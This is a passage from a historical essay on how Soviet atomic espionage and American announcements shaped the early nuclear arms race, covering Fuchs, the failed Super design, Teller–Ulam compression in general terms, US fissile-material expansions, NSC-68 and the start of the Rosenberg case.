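A theft that moves *D* forward brings the test forward only if the design would otherwise have been ready after the material. The Soviets had the design in 1945 and the plutonium in 1949, so stealing the design a year earlier would have saved them no time. The theft saved only as much time as their own designers would have needed after the plutonium was ready, had they worked unaided. The model leaves out any help that spies gave with the reactors, which would have moved *M* forward too.

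### Estimates of the time saved

| Who | Time saved on the fission bomb | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951 | At least 18 months | How much faster the American project would have gone with the same information |
| Hirsch and Mathews, 1990 | One or perhaps two years | None given |
| David Holloway, 1994 | Roughly two years | Soviet physicists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence |

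The Joint Committee's staff credited the 18 months jointly to Fuchs, Greenglass, and two physicists who had worked on the wartime atomic project in Canada, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo. The staff reasoned that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets learned by the end of 1945, its project would probably have been at least 18 months further along by 1951. Fuchs could tell the Soviets which uranium process had worked best. The staff pointed out that the United States, not knowing this in advance, had built three separate plants, each using a different process.

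This reasoning has some force, but it assumes that Soviet delays had the same causes as American ones, and a country short of uranium gains less from knowing which plant to build. The staff also had the wrong list of spies. They left out Hall and included Pontecorvo. The main offense they could prove against Pontecorvo was that he had fled east with his family in September 1950. They thought he might have been passing on reactor data since 1943, but called this speculation.

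Holloway, a historian of the Soviet program, started from what Soviet scientists could do. *Stalin and the Bomb* stresses their ability and the importance of uranium supply. This approach is better because it concerns the country that built the bomb. The second Soviet test, in September 1951, used an improved design and came 25 months after the first. That seems to support his dates, but it does not show what the Soviet designers could have done alone, because by then they had learned from the first bomb, and Fuchs had given Soviet intelligence some improved American designs in 1948.

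These estimates also help explain why the CIA's forecast was wrong by almost four years. If the spies saved the Soviet Union about two years, they account for roughly half of the error, and the mistake about uranium could account for the rest. After Fuchs's arrest, it was easy to blame him for the whole error.

### Why the Super would not burn

Fuchs left Los Alamos on June 15, 1946, two months after the secret conference on the Super. Hans Bethe's *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952) lists what American scientists believed when Fuchs left. They thought that a mixture rich in tritium would burn, that pure deuterium probably would too once ignited, and that a modest amount of tritium would be enough to ignite it. They expected the initial heating of the tritium mixture to be the hardest part.

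The Super was a long cylinder of liquid deuterium with a fission bomb at one end. Deuterium nuclei repel each other and fuse readily only at many hundreds of millions of degrees, hotter than a fission bomb could make them. Tritium and deuterium react about a hundred times as readily, so the plan was to ignite a mixture of the two first.

Ulam's calculation showed that Teller's tritium estimate was far too low. His only help came from Everett and what Bethe called "one computer", which in those days often meant a person who did arithmetic. *Status of Thermonuclear Development* (Teller and Wheeler, 1950) describes the method. Ulam and Everett followed the fuel through time, keeping separate temperatures for the nuclei and the electrons. They estimated how the fragments from each reaction shared out their energy, and tracked where the fragments ended up by following them in three chosen directions.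 More tritium would always help, so the question was how much ignition would take.

Whether the fire would then spread was a yes-or-no question. Burning deuterium loses heat in several ways:

- Electrons give off radiation whenever they swerve past a nucleus.
- That radiation takes still more energy from the electrons it collides with.
- Fast neutrons fly out of the burning region into cold fuel.
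- The hot cylinder expands sideways, which thins the fuel and slows the reactions.

If these losses exceed the heat from fusion, the fire goes out, however much tritium lit it. A 1947 calculation had indicated that the fire would probably spread. Fermi and Ulam's 1950 calculation indicated that it would not, though they thought the result might change if the nuclei reacted two or three times as readily as measurements suggested.

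The measurements kept changing. New results early in 1950 were well below the old ones, but a set completed on August 30 was almost twice as high. More accurate work in 1951 lowered the figures again and made the Super look worse. *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (Goncharov, 1997) reports that von Neumann's calculations on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, had meanwhile supported the pessimistic view of the Super. Hirsch and Mathews add that a much later computer study found that burning might be barely possible, but did not solve the ignition problem.

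### Compression and the Teller–Ulam design

Teller and Wheeler's report also contained the clue to a better design. Every distance that matters to the fire, such as how far a fast particle travels before giving up its energy, shrinks as the fuel gets denser. A ball of fuel just large enough to ignite therefore has a radius *r* inversely proportional to its density *ρ*, and its mass *m* is density times volume:

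*r* ∝ 1/*ρ*, so *m* ∝ *ρr*³ ∝ 1/*ρ*²

Fuel at ten times the density would need only a hundredth as much tritium. Teller and Wheeler called this rule almost exact, provided the surrounding deuterium was compressed equally and one ignored the effect of the container walls. But they had only begun to study how to compress the fuel, and they were thinking of ordinary explosives, which are too weak to help much.

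In December 1950 Ulam suggested saving fissile material by using one fission bomb to compress another. Early in 1951 he and Teller applied the idea to fusion fuel. Ulam wanted to use the shock wave from the fission bomb, and Teller proposed using its radiation instead. They issued a joint report on March 9.

Los Alamos was already preparing a test, code-named George, in which radiation from a fission bomb would heat and compress a little deuterium and tritium. Bethe thought the laboratory had chosen that arrangement over two others largely by accident, and that working on it had drawn attention to radiation and high densities just when they were needed. He described the Teller–Ulam design as the result of several accidents, along with Teller's stubbornness. He wrote that nearly any other scientist would have given up on the hydrogen bomb after the 1950 calculations.

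### What Bethe concluded about Fuchs

Bethe wrote his memorandum in May 1952, partly to correct what he considered the widespread mistaken belief that the Soviets could have developed a usable hydrogen bomb directly from what Fuchs knew. He argued that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong", so a Soviet program based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure". It would be "a most remarkable coincidence", he wrote, if the Soviets had also found the new design.

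*"Different minds" in the H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) quotes a letter in which Bethe wrote that if the Russians had followed the 1946 line, Americans could "only be happy", because the Russians would have wasted their effort. He also warned that publicly intensifying the American program would push the Russians even harder toward a weapon that the United States had every reason to dread.

Bethe had opposed the crash program, so his conclusion supported his position. But his calculations were sound, and the Soviet record has confirmed that the Super was a dead end for the Soviets too. He was wrong to assume that a bad design could not help them.

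### What the Soviets did with Fuchs's hydrogen bomb papers

Soviet intelligence first received details of the Super in September 1945, and the next month *The Times* of London reported the physicist Marcus Oliphant's claim that much bigger bombs were possible. Beria sent the physicist Yakov Terletskii to Copenhagen in November to ask Niels Bohr about them. Bohr told him he believed a bomb made of some new substance was "unreal". Soviet leaders were not convinced, but they still concentrated on the fission bomb. A few theorists under Yakov Zel'dovich began studying fusion in 1946.

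On March 13, 1948, in London, Fuchs gave his contact, Alexander Feklisov, a detailed account of the Super, an American hydrogen bomb design. It included calculations that the tritium mixture would ignite, but only assumed that the deuterium would go on burning. By April 20 a Russian translation had gone to Stalin, Molotov and Beria. They saw it as evidence that the Americans might be making major advances, and demanded a serious effort to match them. On June 10 the Soviet government ordered the weapons laboratory to find out whether a hydrogen bomb could be built. It also gave the Physics Institute in Moscow 48 hours to set up a special group under Igor Tamm that included Andrei Sakharov.

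The Americans were making no such advances, and the program Soviet leaders were racing was almost dormant. Bethe recorded that Los Alamos had cut back its work on large thermonuclear weapons after the summer of 1947, because no design looked promising and the laboratory was short of scientists.

Tamm's group was assigned to check Zel'dovich's calculations on the Super, and its members could not see the stolen papers. In the autumn of 1948 Sakharov devised a different bomb, made of alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, which his colleagues called the Layer Cake. Another member, Vitaly Ginzburg, proposed a solid fuel containing lithium, which produces tritium as the bomb explodes. Teller had invented a similar layered bomb, the Alarm Clock, but only in August 1946, after Fuchs had left Los Alamos. One Soviet intelligence report of 1947 may have contained a hint of it, but Goncharov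 concludes that Sakharov reached the idea independently.

The Soviets also kept working on their own version of the Super, which they called the Tube. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, theorists at five institutes contributed calculations, and the government gave up the design only in early 1954. Bethe had predicted this failure, and the Soviets pursued the design about three years longer than the Americans did.

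Fuchs's papers did contain one valuable idea. In the spring of 1946, he and von Neumann had proposed a new way to start the Super, using radiation from the fission bomb to heat and compress the tritium mixture. This is close to the principle of the Teller–Ulam design, on a smaller scale, and his 1948 account described it. But Soviet designers thought shock waves would ignite the mixture well enough. They kept Fuchs's more complicated arrangement as a backup and never analyzed it.

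Historians disagree about how much this idea mattered to the Americans. Goncharov thinks the George test was based on it. Bernstein (2010) finds that it had no explicit effect on the American program and apparently none on the Soviet one. Either way, both countries had the idea on paper for years without seeing its importance, which shows that a stolen document can contain the right answer and still be of little use to readers working on the wrong problem.

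### How the Soviets responded to American announcements

| American event | Soviet response |
|---|---|
| January 31, 1950: Truman announces that work on the hydrogen bomb will continue | Within four days, the committee in charge of the Soviet atomic project discusses its own hydrogen bomb; a decree follows on February 26 |
| November 1, 1952: the Mike test | On December 2, Beria orders the laboratory to "marshal every effort" |
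| March 1, 1954: the Bravo test, the largest American explosion ever | In March and April, Soviet scientists work out how to compress fusion fuel with radiation |

The decree of February 1950 ordered the laboratory to build both the Layer Cake and the Tube, with the Layer Cake first. The Layer Cake was to yield one megaton and weigh no more than five tons, and the laboratory was to test a smaller model in June 1952. The government ordered tritium production the same day. The 1948 orders had mainly called for research, but the February decree set dates for building a weapon.

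Y-12's history dates the start of the Soviet response to March 14, when an order went out for progress reports, four days after Truman approved the crash program. Goncharov's earlier date is more convincing because he worked from the Soviet documents and because Truman kept the March decision secret, whereas his January statement was public. The Soviets had been working on the hydrogen bomb for some time before Truman spoke, but the timing of the decree suggests that Bethe was right about the effect of public announcements.

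Like the GAC, Soviet designers knew of an alternative to the hydrogen bomb. In July 1950 the laboratory's scientific council considered a fission bomb that would use better explosives to reach several hundred kilotons. The council thought this bomb could compete with the Layer Cake but could not replace the hydrogen bombs, because they would show how to release almost unlimited energy. The Soviets developed the big fission bomb but never tested it.

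The Soviets tested the Layer Cake on August 12, 1953, more than a year late. Unlike Mike, it was a bomb that a plane could carry. But the designers could not make it much bigger, because ordinary explosives could not compress the layers enough. In late 1953 the government backed an enlarged version, which was never tested. An equivalent of the Teller–Ulam design solved the compression problem. The Soviets dropped their first bomb of this kind from an aircraft on November 22, 1955, after halving its yield to protect people living nearby.

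### Did American fallout give away the secret?

Hirsch and Mathews argue that if Fuchs didn't give the Soviets the working design, the United States may have done so by testing Mike in the open air. In a compressed thermonuclear explosion, neutrons are so dense that a uranium nucleus can absorb many almost at once and turn into a much heavier element. Scientists discovered the elements einsteinium and fermium in Mike's debris. A good chemist could infer from such debris that something had compressed the fuel far more than ordinary explosives can.

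Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the Soviets had probably learned of compression from the debris of the Mike test, though he could not prove it. He thought the three years between Mike and the Soviet test of 1955 were about how long it would take to study the debris and build a bomb. British scientists had told him that they got the idea from Soviet debris, which the Americans had shared with them. Vannevar Bush had urged the State Department to postpone Mike. In 1954 he testified that he was sure the test had helped the Soviets, since American analysts had learned a good deal about the first Soviet bomb from its debris.

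Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996) answered the argument in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*, saying that Soviet analysis of debris was not yet good enough to produce useful results from Mike. As designers, they had an interest in denying that they had copied, as did Goncharov, who joined the Soviet program in 1952 and helped develop the 1955 bomb.

The documents support them, though. Sakharov had suggested in January 1949, almost four years before Mike, that an extra plutonium charge might compress the Layer Cake before it exploded, so the Soviets did not need debris to learn that compression would help. They lacked a way to achieve it, and debris would show only that the fuel was dense, not what had compressed it. In January 1954, fourteen months after Mike, Zel'dovich and Sakharov were still proposing to compress the fuel with hot gases from the fission bomb,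 and showed no sign of understanding that the bomb's radiation could do it.

Goncharov thinks that news of the Bravo test, a few weeks later, had more effect. It convinced Soviet scientists that the Americans had an efficient method for making very large bombs. They already knew that neither the Tube nor a single-stage Layer Cake could be that method, so they put all their effort into finding a two-stage design that worked. American testing therefore probably helped them by showing that a solution existed, rather than by revealing the bomb's chemistry. Debris may have helped too, since Goncharov mentions that the scientists drew on all the information they had.

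### Why officials assumed the worst

American officials had reason to suspect leaks before they knew about Fuchs. In February 1947 the *New York Times* reported that Bernard Baruch, who had represented the United States in talks on atomic control, had warned the Joint Committee that Soviet delegates' questions and phrases seemed to depend on secret information. But such clues could show only that some secrets had leaked.

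After the arrests, investigators could find out what each spy had been allowed to see. They had much weaker evidence of what he passed on, and almost none of what Soviet scientists made of it. The Joint Committee's staff filled these gaps with assumptions. They wrote that the government had to take for granted that the Soviets now had "every scrap" of what Pontecorvo knew, whether or not he had been a spy. They thought it "prudent to assume" that May had told the Soviets nearly everything important.

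That rule makes sense for deciding which secrets are no longer safe, but it is a poor way to estimate a rival's weapons because it assumes the rival has already used everything a spy saw. In fact, Greenglass could not explain what he had seen, Tamm's group was not allowed to read the papers, and the designers set aside the best idea in them. The Soviets also could not produce the plutonium until they had the reactors. General Loper's estimate of February 1950 took the same reasoning to its extreme.

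Bethe was right about the Super but erred in the other direction, underestimating what Soviet physicists could do on their own. The Soviet thermonuclear program began in 1948, but Bethe (1954) allowed only that it might have begun by 1949, and thought the opposite conclusion "equally justified".

The United States got its first direct evidence of Soviet progress on the hydrogen bomb in August 1953, when American planes collected debris from the Layer Cake test. A panel under Bethe analyzed it and concluded that the device was not a true hydrogen bomb. Truman had ordered preparations for hydrogen bomb production more than three years earlier.

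## How much of the arms race the revelations explain

The news of the Soviet test was the main reason the United States turned to the hydrogen bomb when it did. Fuchs's exposure probably brought forward the plants for producing it by some months. Neither explains much of the growth in the American atomic stockpile up to 1953, and the large rise in defense spending came only with the Korean War. The timing of military requests is the best evidence for separating these causes, because a revelation cannot have prompted a request the military already wanted to make, though it may have helped the request win approval.

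### Six accelerations

| Acceleration | Date | Stated reason | Requested before the revelation people credit? | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More fissile material | October 19, 1949 | Military requirements for more bombs | Yes, the military was preparing the request before the Soviet test | Almost nothing, since Truman asked Congress for no new money that session |
| Feasibility order | January 31, 1950 | The Soviets might build a hydrogen bomb | No, the campaign began after the Soviet test | A short presidential statement the same day |
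| Crash program | March 10, 1950 | Preparing early for production would save time | Partly. The Joint Chiefs had backed feasibility work in November, but asked for an all-out effort only after Fuchs's arrest | Nothing |
| NSC-68 | April 1950, approved in September | Growing Soviet power, including atomic weapons | No, the review followed the Soviet test | Nothing, as the paper stayed secret until 1975 |
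| More fissile material | October 9, 1950 | Military needs after the outbreak of the Korean War | No, Truman ordered the study six weeks after the invasion | New plants, but not how many bombs they would supply |
| More fissile material | January 16, 1952 | Meeting military requirements by 1960 instead of 1965 | Yes, Senator McMahon called for expansion six days before the second Soviet test | The decision and its approximate cost, within three days |

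The increase of October 1949 was well under way before the Soviet bomb, though it looks like a response to it. When Truman approved a production program in April 1949, he already knew that the Joint Chiefs were studying larger requirements. By late July he expected their plan to add about $60 million a year in operating costs, on top of the $300 million for plants, with January 1956 as the target date. He asked his special committee whether the existing program was adequate, whether cuts elsewhere in defense could pay for the increase, and what effect "so great an acceleration of visible effort" would have abroad.

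Arneson's *Tripartite Negotiations Chronology* (1949) records that on August 2 George Kennan, who headed the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, suggested questioning the size of the program because of its psychological effect at home and abroad. He had an uneasy feeling that the country was "traveling down the atomic road rather too fast", and he thought it might be best never to use the bomb. Acheson and his colleague Dean Rusk replied that never using it would be hard to justify if that meant great loss of life or defeat in a war. Kennan did not claim to feel strongly about the size of the program.

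On September 14, when most officials who knew about the radioactive samples believed the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, the AEC discussed the draft report recommending the increase. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the Defense Department alone had concluded that more bombs would serve the national interest. The AEC and State Department staffs had checked only the technical and diplomatic aspects and had seen no evidence for the military requirement. Secretary Johnson would not let the AEC, as the "producer" of bombs, help the military "consumer" decide how many it needed. Lilienthal objected to this arrangement but sent the report to Truman.

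The Soviet test therefore probably did more to end scrutiny of the expansion than to motivate it. Without the test, Truman might have trimmed or delayed the plan, since he had worried about its cost in July, but he is unlikely to have rejected it. Even the GAC, which opposed the Super, wanted more fissile material. Oppenheimer told Lilienthal that the committee was not satisfied that production was at "either the maximum or the optimum scale".

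Truman also played down the expansion. He refused to ask Congress for the money in the last days of its session, partly because he thought doing so would exaggerate his administration's reaction to the Soviet test. The AEC had to start with $30 million from its existing budget. The plan included about $30 million for a water system to run a reactor already built at Hanford, and up to $350 million for K-31, an addition to the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

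The expansion of October 1950 was a response to the Korean War. On August 8 Truman ordered a study of how to increase production quickly, and on October 9 he approved a new enrichment plant in Kentucky and three more reactors at Savannah River. Together they would cost $1.4 billion, about as much as all the facilities the Manhattan Project had built during World War II. By the time Truman approved them, American troops were pursuing the North Korean army northward, and the emergency that had prompted the study looked nearly over.

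The 1952 expansion began with McMahon, who called for a much larger atomic program in a Senate speech on September 18, 1951. The Joint Chiefs drew up requirements in response that October. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the President* (1952), Truman approved a 50 percent increase in plutonium production and a 150 percent increase in enriched uranium at a meeting on January 16, beyond the growth already planned. Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett told him that existing plans would meet the services' minimum requirement in 1965, and that $5 billion would bring the date forward to 1960.

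Lovett also argued that atomic explosives were cheap, saying that a ton of TNT in ordinary bombs cost $1,700 and the same explosive effect from fissile material cost $23. The lower figure apparently leaves out the rest of the bomb and the cost of getting it to a target. General Vandenberg of the Air Force based his argument on the number of Soviet targets, and wanted extra bombs in case American information about them was wrong. He expected both countries eventually to have enough bombs to "do a job on each other", after which the advantage would go to whichever was better prepared to use atomic weapons on the battlefield.

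The officials at this meeting were worried about the Soviet Union, and Lovett warned that its atomic strength would soon be very dangerous, but they expected that growth and were planning for it. Their main reasons for the expansion were the target list and new weapons that the Army and Navy could use as well as the Air Force. The record of the meeting contains no mention of espionage or any Soviet test. The enrichment plant in Ohio and the two very large reactors at Hanford belong to this 1952 expansion, though accounts of the period often combine it with the one of 1950.

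### Why the stockpile lagged behind the decisions

| Year | American bombs, end of year | Soviet bombs, end of year | American defense spending, fiscal year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | $13.2 billion |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | $13.7 billion |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 | $23.6 billion |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | $46.1 billion |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | $52.8 billion |

The American bomb counts are declassified official figures. The Soviet counts are later, less certain estimates by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen. They probably overstate what the Soviets could have used, since Burr found that the Soviets had few deliverable weapons at the end of 1951. The spending figures come from the White House budget office. Fiscal years then ended on June 30, so the 1950 figure covers the year that closed five days after the Korean War began.

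The American stockpile grew almost sevenfold in four years, which looks like a rapid reaction to the Soviet test. Most of this growth must have had earlier causes, because a new plant takes years to contribute to the stockpile. The AEC has to choose a site, find money and contractors, and build the plant, and a new reactor then needs weeks or months to make its first plutonium. If *S*(*t*) is the stockpile at the end of year *t* and *P*(*t*) is the number of bombs added that year, ignoring the few that tests used up and old bombs taken apart,

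*S*(*t*) = *S*(*t* − 1) + *P*(*t*)

and *P*(*t*) depends mostly on plants that the government ordered by the year *t* − *L*, where *L* is the lead time.

| Plant | Ordered | Started up | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two additional reactors at Hanford | 1947 | October 1949 and October 1950 | 2 to 3 years |
| K-31 enrichment building | October 1949 | Around the end of 1951 | About 2 years |
| First Savannah River reactor | May 1950 | December 28, 1953 | 3 years and 7 months |
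| Plants of the 1952 expansion | January 1952 | Officials expected results in 1957 or 1958 | 5 to 6 years |

Plants ordered after the Soviet test therefore contributed almost nothing to the 268 bombs added in 1950 and 1951. Those bombs came from the wartime factories, the new Hanford reactors, and better designs, tested in 1948, that got more bombs out of the same material. K-31 could have contributed to the 731 bombs added in 1952 and 1953, but it was part of the expansion that the military had begun to seek before the test. Some of the increase may also have come from faster production at existing plants. The Atomic Energy Commission reported running all of them at full capacity during 1950.

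The plants ordered during the Korean War had their effect later. Enriched uranium production in the second half of 1953 ran at about twice the average rate of 1952, and the stockpile passed 3,600 warheads in 1956 and 18,000 in 1960. The effect of the 1950 and 1952 decisions on the arms race therefore appears in those years.

The Soviet figures lag in the same way. The 25 bombs of 1951 came from reactors that Stalin's government had ordered in the 1940s, before any of Truman's announcements. American announcements could change Soviet bomb designers' priorities within weeks, as happened with the decree of February 1950, but could not quickly change their plutonium supply.

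The public knew none of these numbers. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's 1950 background papers described the American stockpile only as "considerable". The committee's own members did not have the figure either, and Borden was still asking for it in September 1949, in the same paper that called for many more bombs. When Americans learned that the Soviets had the bomb, they did not know that the United States had about 170 and the Soviets perhaps one. If they had known, the news might have alarmed them less, though they would also have learned how few bombs their defense plans relied on.

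### What NSC-68 took from the Soviet test

Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan at the Policy Planning Staff, was the main author of NSC-68, the strategic review Truman ordered on January 31. The order tied the review to Soviet atomic weapons, but the study the National Security Council had requested earlier that month was broader. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the idea to Admiral Souers and quotes the council as asking about American commitments and risks "in relation to our actual and potential military power". The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* also places the paper in the context of a bad half-year for American foreign policy, which included both the Soviet bomb and the Communist victory in China.

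The test led Nitze's group to set 1954 as the deadline for an American military buildup. They used an intelligence estimate that the Soviets would have 10 to 20 atomic bombs in mid-1950 and 200 in mid-1954, and judged that a surprise attack with 200 could do the United States very serious damage. They argued that by then an American threat to answer a small Soviet advance with atomic bombs would no longer be believable, because the Soviets could reply in kind. The United States would therefore need enough ordinary troops, ships and planes to resist without starting an atomic war. The estimate was too high, since the Soviets probably had about 150 bombs at the end of 1954, but it was far closer than General Loper's.

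This was an argument against relying on atomic bombs. It still called for more of them, and for hydrogen bombs if they proved feasible, but it held that the value of an atomic lead would fall as the Soviet stockpile grew. McMahon and Borden drew the opposite conclusion from the same test. In September 1949 Borden pointed out that the United States had spent no more than one-thirtieth of its military budget on nuclear weapons since the war, and asked whether that was enough.

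NSC-68 did not include a cost estimate, which Acheson had advised leaving out. The drafting group privately expected defense to cost about $40 billion a year, roughly three times the current budget. Truman had set a ceiling of around $13.5 billion for the coming year. In April he declined to approve the paper and asked what it would cost. In early May he told reporters that the next defense budget would be smaller than the current one. Secretary Johnson had built his reputation on cutting defense spending, and the budget office opposed a large increase.

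Truman had thus kept his ceiling on defense spending for eight months after the Soviet bomb became public. North Korea invaded the South on June 25, 1950, and within months Congress was voting money on the scale that Nitze had wanted. Truman approved the conclusions of NSC 68 on September 30. Acheson later said that Korea had saved the plan's supporters.

Most of the increase in American defense spending during the Korean War appears to have paid for rearmament elsewhere, including troops for Europe and the larger Air Force. Spending in the fiscal years 1951 to 1953 came to about $122.5 billion, roughly $81 billion more than the $41.2 billion or so it would have been at the 1950 rate. The Congressional Research Service has put the cost of the war at about $30 billion, which would be a little over a third of the increase. The estimate is rough, because the services did not keep separate accounts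 for everything they sent to Korea. But it suggests that the war made the money available and that the fears behind NSC-68, including fear of the Soviet bomb, helped shape how the government spent it.

### What historians have argued

David Alan Rosenberg, in articles published in 1979 and 1983, traced the arms buildup to military planning. Truman's budgets were tight, so planners came to rely on an atomic offensive as the cheapest way to fight the Soviet Union. They turned lists of targets into requirements for bombs, and the lists grew as intelligence improved. Civilians seldom saw the plans or challenged the requirements. The meetings of September 1949 and January 1952 fit this account very well. It is the best explanation of the three production increases, although the Korean War determined when Truman approved the second.

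It is less convincing about the origin of the hydrogen bomb program. The military had not asked for the Super before the Soviet test, and on November 3, 1949, Strauss remarked that the AEC did not know whether the military wanted it. Strauss, Borden, McMahon, and a few scientists pushed for it, and the Joint Chiefs joined them later that month. Officers who already depended on atomic bombs were easy to persuade, but the civilians who persuaded them were responding to the Soviet test.

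Ken Young and Warner Schilling's *Super Bomb* (2019) describes the development of the hydrogen bomb as a long conflict between organizations, including the AEC, its scientific advisers, the Air Force and the weapons laboratories. This account helps explain why the quarrel lasted years after Truman's decision, but it doesn't predict very well who took which side in 1949, since the five AEC commissioners split three to two, and the physicists at Berkeley and on the GAC disagreed with one another.

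Schilling had offered a different explanation in a 1961 article subtitled "How to Decide Without Actually Choosing". In his view, Truman made the smallest decision that would satisfy his divided advisers and postponed deciding whether to produce the weapon and how to use it. Each postponement seemed to keep his choices open but in practice narrowed them, because the Super's advocates could keep pressing while its opponents had lost their chance to stop it. The March order supports Schilling, since Truman prepared for production without ever returning to the questions he had put off. On this account, the revelations were important because they shortened the time for considering alternatives.

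Other writers think fear of Soviet progress was enough, and that any president who knew the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb would have tried to build one, whoever was advising him. Andrei Sakharov's memoirs are the strongest evidence for this view. He wrote that Stalin and Beria would have taken an American decision to stop as a trick, or as a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have gone on either way. The fear about Soviet intentions was justified, although Strauss greatly overestimated how close the Soviets were to a hydrogen bomb.

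McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, called the episode a missed chance for the United States and the Soviet Union to agree not to test hydrogen bombs, as Fermi and Rabi had suggested. He made this argument in a 1982 essay and again in *Danger and Survival* (1988). Nobody turned the idea into a proposal that Truman could consider, in 1949 or before the Mike test of 1952. Before the Mike test, Bundy was secretary to a government panel under Oppenheimer whose members wanted to postpone the test and approach the Soviets.

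The disagreement between Bundy and his critics is mostly about Stalin. Sakharov's judgment counts against an American promise to stop, but much less against a mutual test ban, which each side could have verified for itself. Bundy's case applies only to hydrogen bombs, though. A ban on testing them would have left all three production increases in place, and the atomic stockpile would have kept growing.

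### Three things that might have gone differently

If the Air Force had detected the first Soviet test and Truman had never announced it, the October expansion would still have gone ahead, because the officials preparing it already knew of the test and the money needed no public debate. Strauss also knew, and he could have argued for the Super inside the government. But the Berkeley scientists would have had no news to react to, and Truman would have faced fewer questions from Congress and reporters, the pressure he blamed for his haste in January. He might have taken longer to decide and perhaps approached Moscow. The secret could hardly have lasted, though. Bacher guessed on September 19 that three hundred people knew it, and Truman would have had to tell the Joint Committee eventually.

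If the Air Force had missed the Soviet test, the Super's advocates would have lost their best argument in the autumn of 1949. Fuchs's arrest would have given them another a few months later, since Venona did not depend on the detection system, and officials would soon have guessed that the Soviets were near a bomb. The Korean War would have added to the pressure. An American hydrogen bomb program would probably have begun anyway within about a year. The weapon might not have come much later, because Teller had been thinking since 1948 about testing thermonuclear reactions, and the AEC had already scheduled the 1951 test series.

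If Fuchs had never been exposed, the feasibility order would almost certainly have been the same, but the crash program might have waited until the Korean War. Truman ordered his study of production five months after he approved the crash program and acted on it two months later, so Fuchs's exposure could have sped up the Savannah River reactors by at most about five to seven months. That made no difference to the Mike test, which took place more than a year before the first of those reactors started up. The exposure may have affected the scientists' morale or Teller's standing, but any such effect is hard to find in the schedule.

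Without the Korean War, the biggest difference would have been in the defense budget. Acheson would have pressed Truman to raise his ceiling, and Truman might have added a few billion dollars, but nothing he did that spring suggests he would have quadrupled spending. The hydrogen bomb work and the 1949 expansion would have continued. The Savannah River plant would probably have had two reactors instead of five, at least at first, and the stockpile of the late 1950s would have been smaller. How much smaller depends on whether the military could have won its 1952 increase in peacetime. Lovett's argument that atomic bombs were cheap might have appealed even more to a president still trying to hold the budget down.

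The Korean War did have some connection to the Soviet bomb, however. Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, needed Stalin's approval to invade, and he visited Moscow in the spring of 1950. Kathryn Weathersby, a historian of the war, has published a Soviet summary of their talks. According to the summary, Stalin thought that the mood in the United States was against intervening, and that the Soviet bomb had strengthened this mood. He also gave other reasons, including the Communist victory in China, so the document doesn't show that he would have refused Kim without the bomb. But his reasoning about the American mood assumed that Americans knew he had the bomb, which Truman had announced the previous September.

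## The Rosenberg case and the politics of domestic security

The FBI arrested Julius Rosenberg three weeks after the Korean War began, and the judge who later sentenced him to death blamed him for the war. By the time of his arrest, the search for Fuchs's associates had become part of a wider campaign against Communists, which the US government had begun more than two years before the first Soviet atomic test. The spy cases strengthened that campaign, which also reached many people who had nothing to do with spying. The campaign affected how the United States treated its nuclear scientists, and Fuchs's arrest damaged atomic cooperation with Britain.

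### From Fuchs to the Rosenbergs

Fuchs did not know the real name of his American courier. The FBI identified him as Harry Gold, who had appeared before a federal grand jury investigating espionage in 1947 and gone free. Gold confessed on May 22, 1950.

Gold could lead the FBI to a second group of spies only because Soviet intelligence had made a mistake five years earlier. According to the FBI's *The Atom Spy Case*, Soviet officers normally kept their networks apart, so that the loss of one would not expose another. In May 1945 Gold was about to visit Fuchs in Santa Fe when his Soviet superior, Anatoli Yakovlev, told him to stop in Albuquerque too, because the woman who was supposed to go there could not. Gold objected, but Yakovlev insisted. On June 3 Gold knocked on David Greenglass's door with a piece of a cardboard food package that matched one in Ruth Greenglass's handbag. He paid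 Greenglass $500 and left with sketches and notes on the bomb.

In June 1950 Gold told the FBI about a soldier he had met in Albuquerque. Benson and Warner (1996) report in *Venona*, a documentary history published by the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), that the FBI had suspected since February that one agent in the Venona cables was an enlisted man at Los Alamos. Greenglass confessed on June 15 and named his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

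Rosenberg had expected this. Greenglass later testified that Rosenberg told him to leave the country soon after Fuchs's arrest, and came back in May with a newspaper that carried Gold's picture. He gave Greenglass $5,000 in two payments and had him memorize instructions for meeting a Soviet contact beside a statue of Columbus in Mexico City. But Ruth had been badly burned in an accident and had just given birth, and the family stayed in New York. Greenglass spent $4,000 of the money on his lawyer.

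Other members of the group fled. Morton Sobell, a radar engineer and college friend of Rosenberg's, flew to Mexico with his family on June 22. Mexican authorities seized him in August and handed him to the FBI at the Texas border. Two more engineers, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, reached the Soviet bloc and made careers there designing electronics.

The FBI arrested Julius on July 17, but he would not talk. Two days later FBI director J. Edgar Hoover wrote to the attorney general that "proceeding against his wife might serve as a lever in this matter". Agents arrested Ethel Rosenberg on August 11, as soon as she testified before a grand jury. Kobrick (2013) adds in *The Rosenberg Trial*, a history for the federal courts, that a prosecutor told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that convicting her would help "break" Julius.

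In the summer of 1947 the codebreaker Meredith Gardner reported that Soviet cables mentioned an agent with the cover name LIBERAL, whose wife was named Ethel, was 29 and had been married for about five years. According to Benson and Warner, the FBI matched this description to the Rosenbergs only in late June 1950, after Greenglass had named Julius. The government therefore had two largely separate grounds for thinking Julius was a spy, the cables and Greenglass's statements, but it was willing to use only the statements in court.

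### The charge and the trial

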